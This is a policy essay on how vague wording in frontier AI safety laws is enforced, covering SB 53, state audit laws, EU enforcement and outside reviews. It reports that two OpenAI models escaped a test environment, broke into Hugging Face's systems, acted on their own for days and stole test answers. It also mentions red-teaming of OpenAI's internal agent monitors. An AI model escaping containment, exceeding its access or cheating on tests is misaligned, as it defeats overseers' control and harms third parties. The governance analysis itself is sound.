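The wording favours the critics' reading. The safeguards column contains the actual requirements, and OpenAI could have put a condition on this one there but didn't. OpenAI's reading still has some merit, because a model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to escape anyone's control, and another table in the framework lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a response to long-range autonomy.

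Even on OpenAI's reading, the company still had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It had no robust test for this, so it relied on its own experts' judgement and on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Zvi points out that this was inconsistent. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and it could not rule out long-range autonomy either.

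The system card itself contained evidence to the contrary. Testers from the US government had seen the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after "tens of hours". OpenAI wrote that its own hacking tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". These results make it harder to rule out that the model could carry out a whole attack without direction, though neither proves that it could.

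OpenAI had some protection in place, having monitored its staff's use of such models for five months. It said the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. But this monitoring took place after the event, and OpenAI acknowledged that it would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report that its framework describes.

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan, 2026). The California attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune covered the dispute again in July and reported no action by the state.

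A court could settle what the table meant, but only the attorney general can bring the case, so the Midas Project could do little beyond publishing its complaint. If the attorney general takes no public action, developers will learn that an arguable reading brings them only some bad press, and the wording will stay unclear.

Zvi also noticed that the law awkwardly favors developers whose frameworks commit them to less, since they would have had nothing to explain in OpenAI's position. OpenAI was in trouble because its framework contained a demanding commitment and because it had been open about what it had and hadn't done.

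### An incident outside the definitions

The question of autonomy came up again in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. They reportedly operated on their own for days, according to Nolan's article in Fortune that month. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also rated High for cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

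Critics also thought the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Johnston agreed but thought this could be disputed, because the definition covers a model that can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the break-in may not have included the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the level. In August it described the break-in and the evidence that its Astra model might be Critical as separate developments, so it never conceded that the models in the break-in had reached that level.

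The models stole the answers to a test and nobody was hurt, so the break-in did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The law defines a "critical safety incident" as one of three kinds of actual harm: death or injury after someone gains access to model weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in a single incident.

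The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the break-in met those conditions. OpenAI revealed the break-in even though, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which relays a report by Politico, it fell outside the rules on both disclosure and enforcement.

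Here the precise part of the law did not cover a serious event, but officials still put pressure on the company without a specific rule to cite. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its test environment was really isolated.

Later that month, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. The extension would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed an earlier California bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. The extension would also bind OpenAI's rivals, which makes it more attractive to OpenAI now that it has slowed its own work.

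### Softer wording in the enforceable documents

A developer that fears the attorney general can rewrite its framework or, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did, give the state a different one.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy" and could go beyond legal requirements. Gallagher calls the new framework significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

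SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it justifies the change publicly. Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments as models became more capable or competition grew. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its own promise to pause. That promise was not in the framework it had given the state, and SB 53 would have allowed the change even if it had been.

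OpenAI followed in May 2026, three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. It announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about its legal obligations, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis of its own approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document is now the company's official framework under SB 53.

| | Preparedness Framework (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
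|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm covered | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model | Mostly an area for research | A risk category with three levels |
| Response at the top cybersecurity level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | "Appropriate" mitigations, and no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |

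The two documents describe the top level of hacking ability in almost the same words. But the older document lists required safeguards next to each level, while the newer one gives examples of what a model at that level can do. The newer document's section on safety mitigations does not repeat the clause that OpenAI had called ambiguous. OpenAI uses a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a level, and it also decides how much risk is acceptable.

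The enforceable document covers more kinds of harm, and smaller ones, but commits the company to less. If OpenAI released another model in the same circumstances as GPT-5.3-Codex, critics would find it much harder to show that the company had failed to comply with its legal framework. They could still accuse it of misleading the public, because SB 53 bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which would include statements about a voluntary policy.

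Two companies are too few to prove that the law caused the softer wording. Both were loosening or rewriting their voluntary frameworks at about the same time, even though those carried no fines. Williams and Freund had feared that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which could happen with or without a statute. But a company has little reason to create a second document unless it wants to treat its legal promises differently from its voluntary ones.

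Keeping two documents is defensible because companies would publish fewer ambitions if each one became a legal duty, and outsiders would have less to judge them by. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra supports this a little, since the threshold that changed its conduct in August was in the Preparedness Framework, which by then was no longer the document it had given California.

### When the regulator can disagree

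Vague wording protects a developer less if someone else can judge its safeguards directly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. These standards are vague, but the duty to meet them comes from the Act, not from the developer's own framework.

The EU's Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under its safety and security chapter, they write a framework, set a limit in advance on the risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that limit. METR (2025) has published an example framework in which developers identify risks, analyse them, and then decide whether to accept them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework follows the same order, and OpenAI describes it as a public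 summary of the framework it uses for the Code.

OpenAI signed the Code in the summer of 2025, as CIO Dive notes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's limit for a single violation.

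If the Commission thinks a safeguard is inadequate, a developer can't settle the matter by showing that it followed its own framework. The EU's vague wording is therefore closer to the kind in the deterrence model, which has an outside judge and a penalty large enough to matter. But the Commission still needs staff who can tell a good safeguard from a bad one, and it has had these powers for only a few months. Its first fine under the Digital Services Act concerned fairly specific duties, so developers may not expect its first AI case to be about whether protection was "adequate".

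### Promises as advertising

A voluntary framework may also expose a developer to general laws against deceptive business practices, which the US Federal Trade Commission and the states can enforce without an AI-specific law. On 1 June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT deceptively and ignored warnings about its dangers.

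Laws against deception apply to what a company tells the public in any document, so Anthropic can't escape them by keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it uses for SB 53. Like SB 53, these laws are hard to enforce against vague wording. A regulator can show that a company did not run a test it had promised to run, but will struggle to show that a claim of "appropriate" testing was a lie. A company worried about such a case might improve its testing or just remove the promise.

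### Approval without stated requirements

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, which Latham & Watkins calls voluntary. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the review became compulsory in practice. He says the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model because of security fears, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies at the government's request.

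Ball complains that literally "nobody knows what the requirements are", because even officials don't seem to know what would satisfy them. A developer facing a standard of "adequate" safeguards can assume that adding more will improve its chances of meeting the standard. But if officials don't know what is enough, another month of safety work may not change their decision. Refusal to allow a release is an enormous penalty, but the developer doesn't know how to avoid it.

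The delay also costs developers money because, Ball says, they earn back much of what they spent on training a model in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up. He adds that Anthropic had released Fable with very restrictive safeguards and could have improved them quickly by seeing how people used the model.

Experts would normally help fill gaps in the wording, as Australia's nursing-home inspectors did. But Ball reports that senior officials dismissed the new head of the government's main AI testing centre within days of hiring him, and that the rest of its staff were under orders to stop work for much of the period. That left decisions to officials who had wide discretion but little of the knowledge needed to use it well.

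Ball is not a neutral observer, since he had worked in the same administration, was about to join OpenAI, and is affiliated with Fathom, which promotes private verification of developers as an alternative. But he accepts that the government's fears about the models were legitimate. His prediction that officials would refuse every general release until they had a safety standard looks too pessimistic, at least for OpenAI, because by 25 July Fortune was describing GPT-5.6 Sol as newly released.

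Ball would instead start from the developers' own safety frameworks and turn the state laws that require them into a federal law. According to Gallagher, the White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would override state AI laws without requiring developers to have safety frameworks. If Congress adopted the recommendations, developers would no longer have to comply with the frameworks they wrote for California, and the federal review would still have no published requirements.

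## Outside reviews of frontier developers and the discretion they leave

Illinois has published its requirements, unlike the federal officials Ball criticised, but it leaves private auditors to decide whether a developer meets them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an outside party each year to audit its compliance. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. New York had earlier passed a similar audit requirement in its RAISE Act. It dropped the requirement after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

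### What the Illinois auditor decides

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one of its sections. That section largely repeats the duties California imposes on developers, including following their own safety frameworks and avoiding misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to check compliance with the duty to report serious incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, because those are in other sections.

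Suppose a developer keeps 38 of the 40 promises in its framework. It broke the other two by publishing one document a week late and releasing one model before outside testers had finished. An auditor who counts promises will find 95 percent compliance and may call that substantial. Another may decide that the early release outweighs the 38 promises kept. The Act allows either conclusion, but it also requires the auditor to describe any "material deviations", so the first auditor could leave out the early release only by treating it as immaterial.

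The auditor must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first phrase for the standards they follow when they audit a company's accounts. Some of those standards also apply to AI audits, such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence to support the opinion. But accounting standards don't specify how many failed attempts to break a filter are enough to show that it works, and few people have audited a frontier developer, so there is little best practice to copy. The first auditors will largely create the practice that later ones call generally accepted, so if their work is shallow, that may become the norm.

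The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An audit firm could arguably meet this requirement by having hired a suitable consultant for an earlier job, and the lead auditor who signs the report need not be an expert. Illinois has no licence or examination for these auditors and no board to discipline them.

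*Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a Korea Times column by two founders of an AI assurance company, says large accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated set of controls but would have to work expertise on frontier models into their methods. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance. Many of these labs also have research relationships with developers, which the column says the law forbids for auditors. That reading seems too strict, because the Act bars an auditor only if it or the developer has a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define that phrase, but an unpaid research partnership probably wouldn't count.

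The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result. It can still replace an auditor that reports a failure, so auditors have the usual incentive to be lenient with a paying client. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can keep the same client or stop its staff from taking jobs there. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers consider a trial audit before the audit requirement takes effect. This could lead a developer to fix faults early, but it would also show the developer which auditors are lenient.

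Developers must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They may still require the auditor to read the materials on site, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, but an auditor who leaves without notes will struggle to defend an unwelcome verdict, and a second team would have little to recheck.

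The developer also controls much of what everyone else sees. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact that version too. The developer must explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. The attorney general might be able to get the full report through an ordinary investigation, but would first need a reason to open one. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

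### Can private auditors make these judgements?

In a committee hearing on 13 May, Senator John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, said he saw nothing in the bill to stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. According to a Capitol News Illinois report carried by CNHI, amendments the following week clarified who could do the audits and what the audits should cover. The amendments also moved the deadline from 2027 to 2028. Curran became a co-sponsor soon afterwards. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that private auditors would still have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification.

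NetChoice, another trade group, went further in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026). It argued that there were no auditors for companies to hire and no written standards for them to apply, and that the audits would become "theater". Some of the wording it attacked, including a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, is not in the Act as passed. But the Act still uses "meaningful human oversight", which NetChoice also considered too vague to audit. A third group, CCIA (2026), asked for a veto and said the state should first find out whether credible auditors existed and what standards they would apply.

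Waiting for credible auditors to appear could take a long time, because few firms will train staff for audits that nobody has to buy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage people to develop the missing methods. The law will probably increase the number of auditors, but its effect on their quality is less certain. After New York City's hiring law created demand for bias audits, some auditors tested software on random numbers.

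The column is also optimistic. It cites Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products, and the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which it credits with building the auditing profession. Both examples support the idea that a profession can grow up around a new need. But electrical testers could directly observe whether a wire caught fire, and Congress did not create the PCAOB to inspect auditors until 2002. If AI auditors took as long to be properly supervised, Illinois audits would be a poor guide to safety for decades.

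Critics of the Illinois audit may overstate how much judgement it requires. The NYU centre points out that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether the safeguards are good enough. A developer that fears subjective verdicts can therefore protect itself by writing precise promises. But the centre notes that several developers' frameworks contain statements that nobody can meaningfully audit, such as one that the company "may also solicit external expert input". It suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. That would help auditors, but they still couldn't find a developer in breach of a promise that commits it to nothing.

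### Following the policy and being safe

A *procedural audit* asks whether a company followed its policy, while a *substantive audit* asks whether the risk is low enough. A company can pass one and fail the other. Suppose its policy requires 100 hours of attempts to break a filter, a written report, and a senior manager's signature. Testers break the filter in the third hour, finish the other 97, and describe the problem accurately in the report, which the manager signs before releasing the model. A procedural auditor can confirm that the company took every step, even though the filter doesn't work. If the filter had survived all 100 hours but the manager had forgotten to sign, the same auditor would have found a violation, even though the product was much safer.

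Anthropic's arrangements include both procedural and substantive reviews. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an outside reviewer checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. This reviewer might confirm that Anthropic wrote the reports it had promised without assessing whether their conclusions were right. An outside review of a Risk Report is substantive because the reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports Anthropic's view of the danger. Anthropic requires this second kind of review only in narrow circumstances, so outsiders check its procedures more regularly than its claims about risk.

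A procedural audit is still useful. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have given an opinion on the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Procedural auditors can also work before scientists agree on how to measure the risk.

It is not entirely clear how closely the Illinois audit examines safety itself. Cooley, a law firm that advises companies on such audits, expects AI audits to involve judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights describes a narrower check. The Act mostly supports the narrower reading, since it tells the auditor to assess compliance. But the section the auditor must check also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer says its model poses very little risk, an auditor can hardly tell whether that is misleading without looking at the evidence. An ambitious auditor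 could use this clause to examine the safeguards themselves, while a cautious one could accept that the developer made the statement in good faith.

Cooley also warns that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, so a negative report carries some risk for a developer even though the Act attaches no separate penalty to one. That risk may lead developers to correct faults before the auditor arrives, but it could also lead them to write less down. Cooley advises them to keep consistent records of tests and incidents and to review which parts of the audit process legal privilege might protect.

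A yearly audit will often be out of date. TechSpective's *Why AI Will Humble Regulators* (2026) points out that developers may change a model's instructions, tools and training between audits, so an auditor can certify one configuration but not the system people later use. An auditor working at the end of 2026 could have criticised OpenAI's releases of GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra but would have been too late to delay them. TechSpective prefers something closer to continuous monitoring, which would cost more and give outsiders much deeper access to the company.

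### State licences for auditors

California has taken up the question of who may call themselves an AI auditor, which Illinois left open. The governor approved one of its two new laws, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, and it became Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the legislative history and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page doesn't include a new state commission on AI standards, although the summary on the same page still mentions one. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of SB 813 that included the commission.

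SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must show its expertise and propose the tests and methods it will use. The agency must also decide when to suspend or remove an organisation, for example over a conflict of interest, weak cybersecurity or a misleading audit report. Verifiers have considerable freedom over method, but the state can examine their choices before designating them.

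California will vet these organisations, but no developer has to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary. If someone later sues a developer, the court may consider an audit done to an identified standard, but the audit doesn't decide the case. Illinois, by contrast, requires developers to hire auditors but does not vet them.

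The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This wording is more realistic than that of the Illinois law because it allows for the possibility that there may be none. It also gives auditors more room to choose their own methods.

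Registration involves no test of competence. An auditor submits its business details, any certifications and a description of its procedures, and the state publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement. Curran's neighbour could probably register. He would break the law if he then did an audit without people who had the necessary skills, but the agency might not find out unless someone complained. It can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants follow their own profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates them.

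AB 1405 is stronger than the Illinois law on conflicts of interest and records. Auditors may not assess their own work or assign someone who worked on the same subject for the developer in the past year. They must keep the evidence behind their results for ten years and tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked access. That disclosure would make a shallow audit easier to recognise if the client published the report, which AB 1405 does not itself require. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit.

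| Measure | Does it require audits of frontier developers? | What the state does about auditors | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Sets requirements but licenses nobody | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | Designates organisations that show expertise and independence | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Registers auditors and can remove them | January 2029 |
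| Connecticut pilot | No | May approve up to five organisations | July 2027 under the original act |

Connecticut's pilot began as part of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a later bill replaced it with a substantially similar version, and a policy institute must evaluate the programme and make recommendations. The start date in the table comes from BABL AI, which sells AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of whether and how to license such organisations. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports these laws, expects legislators there to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

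Illinois can designate federal requirements that developers may follow instead of the state's own, if the federal requirements include "substantially equivalent" or stricter independent audits. State officials would have to decide what counts as equivalent, and a lenient decision could weaken the audit without any change to the Act.

### How far to trust an audit

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate this. In the paper, frontier AI auditing means that outsiders verify developers' safety and security claims and assess their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would have deep, secure access to information that developers keep private.

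At the first level, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. A favourable verdict justifies some confidence in those systems as they were during the audit, if the company was reasonably honest about them. At the fourth level, auditors verify the company's claims continuously, using methods meant to withstand deliberate deception, so a reader could rely on the verdict without trusting the company. The second and third levels give intermediate confidence. Under the proposal, the first level is a starting point for frontier developers generally, and the second is a near-term goal for the most advanced.

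These levels would make the Illinois phrase "substantially complied" more informative. An auditor might reach that verdict after two weeks of reading documents the developer selected, or after months of watching its systems and talking to its staff. Without a label stating the level, both verdicts look the same on a company's website. Labels could also create a new way to game the system. An auditor competing for clients might label a brief audit as a more thorough one, so someone would have to check the label as well as the verdict.

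Brundage and colleagues give auditors considerable freedom to choose their methods, along with safeguards for their independence. That freedom makes sense while methods are changing, because a checklist written in 2026 would probably miss dangers that appear in 2028. But two honest auditors could run different tests and reach different verdicts at the same assurance level. Auditors could reduce such differences by comparing findings on the same case, as King County's restaurant inspectors did.

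Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing audit standards for AI is insufficient and can be harmful. Organisations may produce many inconsistent standards that companies ignore while the technology advances. A company could then choose the standard that suits it and truthfully advertise that it had passed. The paper proposes a permanent board to develop and update audit methods, and compares this with arrangements in aviation, nuclear power, accounting and medicine. The board's auditors would examine the whole development process as well as the finished product.

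This argument helps more in deciding who should write audit standards than in deciding whether to have them. A board would still have to publish something for auditors to follow, and auditors would need time to learn each new version. The companies affected could also gain influence over the board. California's SB 813 partly follows the idea by requiring the state agency to review its criteria regularly. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know things that officials don't, but their employers will have an interest in easy criteria.

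Illinois has no such board. The Act refers to whatever standards are "generally accepted", so its requirements can become stricter as auditors improve, or looser if auditors compete by doing less, without a vote in the legislature.

### What outside reviews have changed

Frontier developers have let some outsiders examine their claims, though no law required it. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model would secretly work against the company's aims. METR agreed that the risk was very low. The review may still have affected the report, since Anthropic had a reason to prepare its case more carefully if it knew that specialists would read it. But outsiders can't compare the report with the one Anthropic would have written without a reviewer.

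A later review, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), offers clearer evidence. It found gaps in how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally, and OpenAI afterwards widened its monitoring. Two researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had tested the monitoring system for three weeks with deep access. The review was not the only reason for the change, because OpenAI was also extending its monitoring in response to the Hugging Face break-in and its fears about Astra. But the review shows that outsiders can find specific problems in a short time if a developer gives them access.

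Such reviews depend on employees speaking frankly to the reviewers. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute its account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

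The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A developer can legitimately limit what employees share with outside reviewers in order to protect secrets. But whichever account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more guarded with auditors. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow, and could be fired for misjudging them, has good reason to say much less than they permit. In the deterrence model, a vague safety standard can produce the same extra caution in a company, but here the caution makes the auditor's work harder.

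The Illinois law does little to reassure such an employee. It gives auditors access to materials but does not expressly let them interview staff. Its whistleblower section protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal officials, to their managers, or to colleagues with authority to investigate, but it does not list the outside auditor. An employee may also have a small doubt about a test that is far from a reportable danger but could help an auditor decide where to look. Legislators could give auditors a right to private interviews and protect employees who answer honestly. Until they do, a developer and its auditor could agree in writing which subjects staff may discuss, and tell the staff before the audit begins.
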